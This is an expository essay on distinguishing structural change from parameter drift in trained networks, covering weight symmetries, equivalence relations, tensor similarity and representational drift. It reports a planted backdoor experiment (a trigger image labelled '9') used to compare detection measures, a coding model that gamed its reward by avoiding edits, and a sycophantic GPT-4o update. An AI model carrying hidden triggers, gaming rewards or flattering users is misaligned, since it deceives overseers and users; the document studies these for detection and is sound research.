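# Distinguishing structural change in trained neural networks from ordinary parameter drift

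## What changes when a trained network changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and further training changes them. Some of these changes are structural, meaning that they reorganise how the network carries out a task, but many are parameter drift, which leaves both the task and the method as they were. Because the weights differ in both cases, a difference alone doesn't show which kind of change has occurred. Someone comparing a network before and after a week of extra training may find that nearly every weight has changed and still not know whether an earlier safety evaluation, or an earlier account of how the network does arithmetic, applies to the new version.

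The number of weights that changed is not enough to distinguish structural change from ordinary drift. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published language models before and after two kinds of further training. Supervised training on example answers changed roughly 85 to 94% of the weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, left between 68.5 and 96% of them unchanged to within 0.00001, although it greatly improved performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept 86% of its weights unchanged through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

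The distance each weight moves is no better a guide, because small movements can have a large effect or almost none. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked with language models that store each weight as a 4-bit code. They let each weight move only within the interval that rounds to the same code, so the stored file did not change. Random movement at a quarter of the permitted range raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 11.34 to 11.39. Models trained under the same kind of limit learned 83 to 99% of a collection of real facts.

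### Basic terms

A network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. Training lowers it by gradient updates. At each step a program takes a small random batch of examples, works out how the loss *L* would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

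θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L for the slope of the loss and η for the step size. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the original network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of added low-rank weights, called an adapter, which an engineer can detach afterwards.

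When a network processes an input, its internal units take on values called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes the input is the network's representation of that input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to test whether they contain some information about the input, such as the tense of a sentence. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

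Ablation tests what a network uses a component for. Researchers remove or neutralise the component and see what gets worse. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) followed three attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, through the training of a language model. One head contributed to the task early, and a second was prominent at step 3,000. By step 32,000, removing either of them improved the task measure. The third still contributed positively at the final checkpoint.

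### Four things that can change separately

Those terms describe a network at four levels: its weights, its representations, its mechanism and its behaviour. Behaviour is the outputs it gives for its inputs. Mechanism is the way its components combine to produce those outputs, which researchers often describe as a circuit. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph that is sufficient to produce a target behaviour. With the input and the arithmetic held fixed, the other three levels can change only if the weights change, but the weights can change while any one of those levels stays the same.

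Some weight changes are symmetries that leave the network's function exactly the same, while others alter the function in ways that a given measure misses. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after fine-tuning on chart patterns had raised its accuracy from 0.136 to 0.985. Restoring one group of attention weights to their earlier values left that accuracy unchanged, but keeping only that group's updates recovered 0.808 of the improvement. The updates contributed to accuracy, but the rest of the fine-tuned network could compensate when they were removed, so the unchanged accuracy was evidence of redundancy rather than of updates that had no function.

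Representations can change while behaviour stays the same. The standard examples come from neuroscience. Zebra finches sing one well-learned song with minimal variation, but the activity that encodes the song in a premotor area of the brain can shift over time, especially after sleep or practice singing. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and similar evidence. It uses the term "representational drift" only for changes that accumulate while task performance holds steady, which excludes learning and noise that averages out over time.

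Networks can use different mechanisms for a task and still have similar accuracy. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that carries the answer to a task. They copied a candidate set's activations from a "donor" input with a different correct answer, then checked whether the network switched to the donor's answer. They compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). One run needed a single attention head to pass a 90% threshold and another needed five, though their accuracies were 99% and 97%.

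The same thing happens within a single run. He and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to track whether a binary sequence holds an odd or even number of ones. Between two checkpoints, the smallest sufficient set fell from four units to three, while accuracy stayed at or near 100%. The drop is somewhat suspect, though, because it occurred when the best three-unit set rose just past the 90% threshold, and a count like this can change even when the underlying success rate has barely moved.

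A measure without such a threshold supports the same conclusion. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where the ability to solve unseen problems appears suddenly, long after the network has fitted its training examples. Truong tracked the frequency spectrum of the vectors each network uses to encode numbers. This spectrum is a signature of the network's circuit. Half of the remaining reorganisation came within a median of 350 steps after the jump in test accuracy, but 90% of it took a median of 1,250 to 1,850 steps, so someone tracking only accuracy would have concluded too early that the process had finished.

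**Behaviour without a new mechanism.** Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to follow the state of the things a text describes. According to *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), they found that fine-tuning can preserve and strengthen a model's existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

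A network's behaviour can also revert without its weights reverting. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) covers models whose weights researchers had edited to push the outputs in a chosen direction. Later fine-tuning sometimes reversed much of the behavioural effect, but it reversed only 0.4% of the edit itself on average, and never more than 2%. The models returned to something like their earlier behaviour through a further change to the weights, while the original edit stayed almost entirely in place.

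### Training and deployment

All of this applies to networks whose weights are still changing, but the weights of most networks in use are fixed. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) criticizes the fact that even agents built to learn from reward typically stop learning once they are deployed. Developers have practical reasons to freeze a model because, as Liu and colleagues point out, benchmark reports, safety reviews and external approvals all refer to one specific file. If a frozen model answers a question differently from one day to the next, the cause is something other than a change in its weights.

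When a language model answers the same prompt differently, the cause is often sampling. The model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually draws from those probabilities at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it take the most probable token every time. This should give identical answers, but frequently doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 requests to one Qwen model, with the same prompt at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

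The same weights can produce different outputs because computers round numbers. Rounding means that (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c), and this tiny discrepancy can reverse the order of two nearly equal candidates for the next token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same weights under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests handled together). One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The spread vanished when they used 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

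Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order of addition partly to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines dispute the role of thread scheduling, since a language model's forward computation gives identical results when repeated on an identical batch. They attribute the variation to batch size, which changes with server load. When they used software that adds in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 of their completions were identical. On either account, a comparison of two checkpoints has to hold the numerical set-up fixed, because otherwise a 9-point difference may have nothing to do with the weights.

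Prompts and product settings can also change how a model behaves. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its quality had fallen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) states that the underlying weights were unaffected. Even Anthropic's own staff, who had full access, at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

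Finally, the provider may have replaced the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch, all released under the same name. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model markedly more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In this case the weights had changed, but users could infer this only from the model's answers. Distinguishing this case from the others without access to the weights requires separate tests.

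Some systems keep learning after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that the company Cursor retrains on its users' reactions, producing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor reported a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for an earlier model, which suggests edits as a programmer types. Such training can change behaviour in unwanted ways. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. When the weights change several times a day, the question of whether the network has drifted or reorganised keeps coming up.

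Liu and colleagues' method makes it harder to divide systems into frozen and learning ones. It stores new knowledge in a separate small file, so the released file stays identical bit for bit while the model that answers users computes a different function. Checking the released file therefore does not show that the served weights are the same.

### Other meanings of "drift"

Engineers also use "drift" for a shift in the data that a model receives. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied such a case at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years and the prediction models had to handle each new one without getting worse on the old ones. This kind of shift can lower a network's accuracy even when its weights are frozen. The change is in the world, and the remedy may well be more training. Parameter drift, by contrast, is movement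 of the weights during continued training that leaves the network's function, or the function of interest, unchanged within ordinary variation.

### Two errors and a working definition

One error is to mistake ordinary drift for structural change. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) set in advance a limit on how far apart two models' answer probabilities could be while still counting as equivalent. The limit turned out to be smaller than the distance between models with the same training history and different seeds, so two such models would have counted as different by chance alone. This kind of error leads to needless re-evaluation and to published reports of reorganisations that a second run would not reproduce.

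The opposite error, missing a real reorganisation, is more dangerous where people rely on an old account of how a network works. Accuracy can hide a reorganisation, as it did in He and colleagues' networks. Outputs can also mislead more subtly. In Zhou's experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned invented facts and then partly forgot them during other training. Restoring them took about 18% fewer updates than teaching the model facts it had never seen, so its accuracy before they were restored understated what remained of the earlier training. However, Zhou does not locate this trace in the network and treats the 18% as a secondary, descriptive figure. Researchers are also poorly placed to notice such changes because most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint, as *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues.

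A workable definition of structural change is a lasting change in how a network computes something, judged at a stated level of description and beyond ordinary variation. "Lasting" excludes fluctuations that the next thousand updates would erase, and "ordinary variation" means the spread among runs that differ only in chance factors.

A claim that a network has changed structurally is incomplete unless it states the level of description, because the same two checkpoints can differ at one level and match at another. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that individual attention heads joined and left a circuit during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Results can also depend on the method of measurement within a single level. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning left the overall geometry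 of the activations largely undisturbed, but it got a substantially different result after breaking the activations down into sparse features, each meant to represent a recognisable concept.

Five kinds of test help determine whether a change meets the definition: comparing it with ordinary run-to-run variation, checking whether the behaviour persists, checking whether the change can be reversed, examining the geometry of the loss, and testing internal mechanisms directly.

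## When two sets of weights count as the same network

Comparing two checkpoints requires a rule for which differences to ignore. Such a rule, called an equivalence relation, sorts all possible sets of weights into groups, and two sets count as the same network if they are in the same group. The most obvious rule groups sets of weights that compute exactly the same function, giving the same output for every possible input. Even under this strict rule, the groups are enormous because networks have symmetries.

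### Symmetries of the weights

The common symmetries, which change the weights but not the function, are permutations, rescalings and rotations. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces each kind to the parts of a network that produce it.

The units in a hidden layer can be permuted because they have no natural order. If an engineer swaps two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same total. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an engineer can also reorder the attention heads within a layer and the units within each feedforward block. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that each block can be reordered independently, so the numbers of possible orderings multiply.

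Whether weights can be rescaled without changing a network's output depends on the layer's non-linear step, called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged.

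Rotating the weights can leave a network's output unchanged where one matrix multiplication directly follows another. If a network computes W₂W₁x, then (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)x gives the same result for any invertible matrix g, including any rotation. A ReLU between the two matrices usually prevents this because it acts on each coordinate separately, but attention allows it. An attention head computes how strongly one token attends to another using the product of a "query" matrix and a "key" matrix, and Zhao and colleagues show that g and its inverse can be inserted between these matrices. In the notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), Cosma Shalizi suspects that something similar holds more widely and warns that it would undermine the practice of interpreting single units. For example, one network might have a unit that responds to a particular person's face while an equivalent network has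 no such unit.

Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even if their weights differ by more than permutation and rescaling. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(0·x + 0) and one that computes ReLU(0·x − 1) both output zero for every input, but no rescaling turns one into the other. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, construct less trivial examples, in which the weights of each pair of neighbouring layers are unique up to permutation and rescaling, but the weights of the whole network are not. An engineer who has corrected for permutation and rescaling could therefore still conclude that two networks compute different functions when they compute the same one.

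### A worked example

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x) + 1·ReLU(−x)

The first unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, and it handles positive inputs. The second has weights −1 and 1 and handles negative inputs. So f(1) = 6 and f(−5) = 5. Three edits to these four weights have very different effects:

| Edit | Distance the weights move | Effect on f |
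|---|---|---|
| Change the first unit's weights from (3, 2) to (1, 6) | about 4.5 | none |
| Swap the two units | about 5.8 | none |
| Set the second outgoing weight to 0 | 1 | f becomes 0 for every negative input |

The edit that moves the weights least is the only harmful one, so no cut-off on distance could separate it from the harmless edits. A more extreme rescaling would make the harmless distance arbitrarily large. Distance in weight space therefore can't be used to determine whether a network has changed.

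A better distance would ignore the symmetries. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) multiply the weights along each path from input to output and compare the products. The first unit's product is 3 × 2 = 6 before the rescaling and 1 × 6 = 6 after it, so the distance is 0. Setting the second outgoing weight to 0 changes the other product from −1 to 0, a distance of 1. They prove that, as long as no weight changes sign, the output changes by at most this distance times the size of the input (for inputs of at least 1). In the example, f(−5) falls by 5, which is exactly the limit. But the path distance does not ignore permutation. Swapping the two units gives a distance of 14, although f stays the same.

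Converting all weights to a standard form before comparing them is more thorough. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives a procedure for networks with one hidden layer and the S-shaped activation function tanh. The procedure removes redundant units, for example by merging two that have identical incoming weights, then flips signs so that each remaining incoming weight is positive, and sorts the units. Two sets of weights have the same standard form exactly when they compute the same function.

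The same work shows that if a network of this type has a redundant unit, an unbroken path of equivalent weights connects any two sets of weights that compute its function. If at least half of its units are redundant, a path of seven straight segments is enough. In principle, the weights of such a network could drift a long way without changing its function along the way.

### Glukhov's argument

Suppose an engineer compares the original f with the version whose second outgoing weight is 0, and tests both on a million positive inputs. The outputs match every time. A single negative input would expose the difference, but the engineer can't tell from these results that such an input exists.

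In *Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* (2026), Vacslav Glukhov argues that finite tests can refute the claim that two networks are the same but cannot establish it. Large enough networks can approximate any continuous function, so for any finite list of tests, there are networks that agree on every test but disagree elsewhere.

According to Glukhov, examining a network's internals does not settle the matter either, because the symmetries give one behaviour many internal descriptions. Anyone who identifies a model with one set of weights has chosen one of many equivalent sets, usually without saying so. Glukhov concludes that anyone who calls a retrained model "the same" or "new" must state the equivalence relation they are using. For a claim about behaviour, this means specifying the inputs covered and the tolerance allowed. A claim about structure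 requires an explicit choice of which internal differences to disregard, which Glukhov calls a gauge fix, a term borrowed from physics. Farrugia-Roberts's standard form is an example.

The same pair of models can match under one equivalence relation and differ under another. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, may change most of a model's weights while keeping its behaviour within a set tolerance. The choice of relation also matters legally, because Annex VIII of the EU's AI Act requires "identification and traceability of the AI system". *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) similarly concludes, in formal terms, that whether someone can uniquely recover a model's concepts depends on the model, the class of models considered and the chosen equivalence relation.

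### Three objections and how well Glukhov answers them

Many engineers would call two systems the same for practical purposes if their outputs agree within an acceptable tolerance. Glukhov replies that no general procedure establishes such agreement beyond the tested inputs, and that functional identity is undetermined and "not merely difficult" to verify.

That is right for an outsider who can only send queries, but too strong for someone who has the weights. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show that a computer can decide whether two ReLU networks compute the same function. The method subtracts one network from the other and checks whether the result is zero everywhere. This is fast for networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm first checks whether the difference has any bends, and if it has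 none, a few evaluations are enough to determine whether it is zero.

Deciding whether two networks agree on every input becomes coNP-complete when they have two or more hidden layers. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method proves agreement efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof translates a logical formula into a network whose output rises above zero only near the assignments of true and false that satisfy the formula. The network is therefore zero everywhere exactly when the formula has no solution, which is famously hard to determine. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding equivalence remains coNP-complete for ReLU networks when their outputs only need to stay within a given distance of each other.

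So the obstacle for ReLU networks is computational difficulty after all. These are worst-case results, and some classes of network are easier to test. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a fast test for three-layer "bottleneck" networks with typical weights, although their complexity analysis suggests the test needs the restrictions on both architecture and weights. Nobody has a practical method for large language models, and Glukhov's conclusion still holds in a weaker form.

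**The internal structure defines the model.** Glukhov replies that structure is not unique, relying mainly on symmetries. This is the least convincing of the replies. Swapping two units changes their order in the file, and hardly anyone would call the result a different mechanism. Symmetries show that the weights are a redundant description, and a standard form can remove the redundancy where one is known.

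Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for Glukhov's conclusion in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside networks, pick out one explanation of a given behaviour, and in their experiments the criteria never did. Several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states. This non-uniqueness concerns a single network with fixed weights, so it remains even after removing every permutation and rescaling.

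Glukhov argues that an organisation still has to decide when two training runs have produced the same system, even if it controls the training process by documenting its data, code and checks. A comparison by Glukhov and colleagues supports this, since a different seed was enough to change how many attention heads a network needed for its task.

Bit-for-bit identity of the stored file is also a chosen relation. It works well for tracing which file a company released. But by this standard, the rescaled network in the worked example is a new model, while a change like Liu and colleagues' is missed because the added knowledge is in a separate file.

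### Tensor similarity

If two networks count as the same when they compute the same function, the ideal tool would measure this directly from the weights. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure, called tensor similarity, in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* They set three requirements: the measure should not depend on a sample of data, it should ignore the symmetries, and it should be practical to compute for large networks. Comparing outputs on test data fails the first requirement, because a sample can miss behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs. Comparing weight matrices entry by entry fails the second.

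All three are probably out of reach for ordinary networks. An efficient measure that reached its maximum exactly when two ReLU networks computed the same function would also solve the coNP-complete problem that Stargalla and colleagues describe. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore change the network. They replace ReLU with a bilinear layer, which passes the input through two matrices, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and mixes the products with a third matrix:

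A(x) = D((Lx̃) ⊙ (Rx̃))

Here x̃ is the input with a constant 1 added, L, R and D are weight matrices, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Each output is then a sum of products of two inputs, with a coefficient for each product. The coefficients form a three-way table of numbers, or tensor:

A_ijk = Σ_h D_ih L_hj R_hk

The entry A_ijk is the coefficient of x̃_j·x̃_k in output i.

Different tables can still represent the same function. Suppose one network computes x₁·x₂ by taking x₁ from L and x₂ from R, and another does the reverse. Both compute the same product, but the first table has a 1 in position (1, 2) and the second has it in position (2, 1), so an entry-by-entry comparison shows no overlap. Symmetrisation removes this discrepancy by replacing each entry with the average of itself and its mirror image, which gives both tables ½ in both positions. Each function of this type then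 has exactly one table.

The last step measures the angle between the two tables as if they were long vectors:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A | M | B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1. The matrix M carries out the symmetrisation and sets how much each entry counts, and the lengths in the denominator use the same M. The similarity is guaranteed to equal 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input. For deep networks the full table would be far too large to store, so the algorithm works through the layers one at a time. It also symmetrises each layer separately, because symmetrising the whole network at once would take too much computation.

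These choices amount to an equivalence relation of the kind Glukhov asks for, but it has some debatable features. It treats a network as unchanged when all its outputs are doubled. The network's top answer would stay the same, but if the outputs feed into probabilities, the network would become much more confident. The measure also depends on an imaginary dataset, because Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose M so that the score matches the average agreement of the outputs on random inputs from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

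They tested how much this matters on a toy task in which networks find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and actual agreement of outputs exceeded 0.9 for eight of the distributions, but was 0.61 for the one where the fourth number was always −10. The networks never had to choose that number, so many of their weights had no effect on the answers but still affected the similarity score.

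### What the experiments with tensor similarity found

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer network to read house numbers from street photographs. It learned the digits 0 to 4 first, then the others one at a time. After it learned 9, they continued training on all ten digits as a control, then left out the 9s so that the network would forget them, then brought the 9s back. Each stage lasted 20 passes through the data, and validation accuracy reached 83 to 85% at every stage.

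Tensor similarity separated the stages with a 9 from those without one. Restricting the comparison to the part of the table that produces the answer "9" made the split almost total. The checkpoint that had forgotten 9 resembled those that had never learned it and had a similarity near zero to those that knew it. Comparing weights or outputs gave a much weaker signal. In the control stage, the weights kept changing but the checkpoints stayed in the same group, as they should under ordinary drift.

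**Grokking** is the usual name for the delayed jump in test accuracy that Truong studied. A single bilinear layer learned addition modulo 113 from 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and its accuracy on the rest jumped from chance to perfect. The similarities between checkpoints fell into three blocks, corresponding to the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. But the frequencies the network uses to encode numbers settled only near the end of the 100,000 training steps, well after the jump, and Truong's networks showed the same lag.

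A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a small black diamond in the upper-right corner of the picture as the trigger. They added it to 10% of the training images and labelled them all "9". The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing.

To compare methods, they used a score Δ, the average similarity of checkpoints within the "before" and "after" groups minus the average similarity between the groups. A higher Δ means a sharper split.

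| Measure | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights compared entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, answer "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Testing with the trigger gives the clearest signal but requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity needs no images, but 0.24 is not much above 0.15, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how large a Δ equally long harmless training would produce. To get the 0.43, an inspector would first have to notice that "9" was the answer to examine.

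They also trained a small two-layer language model and compared 101 checkpoints. The older measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions. Nobody had planted a known change in this model, so it is less clear what the transitions correspond to.

Tensor similarity requires a modified architecture because most current language models contain functions that do not reduce to sums of products, which it cannot handle. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that bilinear models can perform about as well as standard ones, but their toy task shows a possible drawback. A single bilinear layer without added constants cannot distinguish x from −x, which limited accuracy to about 50% or less on six of the nine distributions.

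A further limit is that tensor similarity's guarantee covers only the functions that networks compute, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present the measure as a way to verify that two networks run the same internal logic. Two networks that compute the same function by different internal routes should score 1. The measure does add sensitivity to inputs that nobody tested, which is valuable because two mechanisms that agree on the training data often disagree elsewhere.

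### Difficulties in defining structural change

Near-perfect agreement between two networks at one level of description may imply nothing about the next level. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a large family of models that includes standard language models. These models turn each input into a vector and hold another vector for each possible answer. The more closely the two vectors match, the more probable the answer. If two models give exactly the same probabilities, however, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, a single linear map converts one model's representations into the other's.

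Two models can give almost equal probabilities and still have representations that no linear map relates. The proof starts with one model and builds a second by shuffling which vector belongs to which answer, then moving the inputs' vectors so that each keeps its angle to its own answer's vector. Lengthening all the answer vectors makes both models nearly certain of the same answers, so the gap between their probabilities shrinks towards zero, but there is still no linear map between their representations. Some image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had similarly good accuracy but substantially different representations. They also define a stricter distance between sets of probabilities, and closeness by that distance does guarantee similar representations.

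A change can survive one kind of further training and disappear under another. The house-number network kept its ability to read 9s through 20 more passes over all ten digits, then lost it during 20 passes without any 9s. A claim that a change is lasting can therefore be tested only if it names both a period and a class of disturbances, such as more of the same training or training that omits a digit.

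Many small steps can add up to a reorganisation even when no single step looks like one. For example, if a tensor turns steadily by 5 degrees between checkpoints, neighbouring checkpoints have a cosine similarity of 0.996 and look unchanged, but after 18 steps the similarity to the starting point is 0. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one would miss this change, so a fixed reference checkpoint is essential. Even then, the date given to the reorganisation depends on the similarity threshold chosen.

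Being "within tolerance" is not a true equivalence relation, because A can be close to B, and B to C, when A is far from C. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses two criteria for comparing networks, neither of which is right for every purpose. The first requires the outputs to stay within a distance ε, so it has this problem. The second requires the same top answer, which avoids the problem provided there are no ties. But it ignores a rise in confidence from 51 to 99%, and counts a drop from 51 to 49% between two options as a difference.

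### Candidate definitions

Under the changed-function definition, a network has changed structurally if it gives different outputs for some inputs. This definition is clear, and tensor similarity can measure the change in networks of the right type. But it is too broad, because nearly every training step alters the outputs slightly, and learning one new fact alters them noticeably without reorganising anything. It also misses changes in how a network computes the same outputs.

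**Changed use of input features.** A network might start to rely on different properties of its input, as the house-number network did when it began to respond to a black diamond. Work on the loss landscape defines two networks as mechanistically similar if they share invariances, meaning that they ignore the same changes to their inputs. This definition excludes small numerical shifts and captures differences that matter for safety. But researchers have to choose which features to vary, and someone who had not thought of black diamonds would have missed the backdoor.

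**Changed causal organisation** comes closest to the working definition of structural change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes circuits as graphs that show how components causally interact. A structural change would then be a change in the graph, which can happen while the function stays fixed. In the version of the worked example whose first unit has weights (1, 6), splitting that unit into two copies with weights (1, 3) leaves the function the same. But ablating one copy only reduces f(1) from 6 to 3, because the other copy still contributes, whereas ablating the original unit reduced it to 0.

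Whether this change counts as structural depends on the equivalence relation. Under a standard form that merges identical units, such as Farrugia-Roberts's, the two versions are the same network, but an ablation test distinguishes them. If one fixed network admits several circuits, as the results of Méloux and colleagues suggest, two analyses of identical weights could produce different circuits. A difference between the circuits of two checkpoints is therefore evidence of change only if the method gives stable results on unchanged weights.

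Two networks can give the same answers now and still respond differently to further training, which may matter a great deal if they will go on learning. Zhou's language model, for example, needed fewer updates to recover facts it had partly forgotten than to learn new ones.

Under this definition, even a symmetry can matter, because it can change how fast a network learns. The first unit in the worked example multiplies positive inputs by 6, whether its weights are (3, 2) or (1, 6). A small gradient step changes that multiplier at a rate proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for (3, 2) and 37 for (1, 6). The rescaled network therefore learns almost three times as fast from the same example. If the training method instead moved every weight by an equal amount, the rates would be proportional to the sums of the weights, 5 and 7. Any claim about readiness to learn must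 therefore specify the training method as well as the task.

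## How weights drift while performance stays the same

Neuroscientists call it representational drift when neural activity gradually changes while performance holds steady. Cells in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, gradually change what they respond to even when an animal keeps returning to the same place. Van der Veldt and colleagues list similar observations in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. Drift is fastest in the hippocampus and slower in areas that handle raw sensation or movement. But bats that fly fixed routes keep very stable spatial responses, and some face-selective neurons in monkeys hold their preferences for months.

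The changes count as drift only if they accumulate, so a cell that responds more strongly one day and returns to normal the next has not drifted. Single cells drift, but the information researchers can read from a large population of them often stays comparatively stable.

### Two directions of movement

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out how ordinary training can produce such drift. They used a two-layer linear network. The first weight matrix, U, turns an input x into a hidden representation Ux, and the second, W, turns that into the output WUx. They trained the network to reproduce its input, one random example at a time, with a small penalty γ on large weights.

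If U rotates the hidden representation and W reverses the rotation, neither the output nor the penalty changes. The best weights therefore form a continuous surface:

WWᵀ = I − γΣ⁻¹, U = Wᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and Σ describes how the inputs vary. Replacing W with WQ for any rotation Q leaves WWᵀ unchanged, so every rotated version of W is an equally good solution.

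A network with one weight in each layer, w and u, illustrates this. Ignoring the penalty, it reproduces its input perfectly whenever wu = 1. On a graph of w against u, these solutions form a curve along the floor of a valley in the loss. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) raises the product to 1.21 and increases the loss. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.909) keeps the product at 1, so the loss stays the same. The example shows only the difference between these two directions; it can't show rotation because it has a single hidden unit.

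**Across the valley**, training pulls the weights back. Suppose they are a distance ρ from the floor, in a direction where the wall has curvature λ. One training step with learning rate η (the step size) reduces the distance by ηλρ. It also adds a random kick, because one example gives only a noisy estimate of the average slope:

ρ_new = (1 − ηλ)ρ − ηξ

The noise ξ has an average of zero and a variance of s². After enough steps the pull and the kicks balance, so the variance V of the distance stops changing. It must then satisfy V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²s², which for a small learning rate gives

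V ≈ ηs² / 2λ

This is the variance of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of random motion with a restoring pull. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derive it for every direction across the valley. The fluctuations are larger when the learning rate is higher and smaller when the valley wall is steeper, but further training does not change their size.

**Along the floor**, λ is zero and nothing pulls the weights back. If each step adds an independent random change, the variance grows by the same amount per step, so the typical distance travelled grows with the square root of the number of steps. This diffusion is limited only by the extent of the floor.

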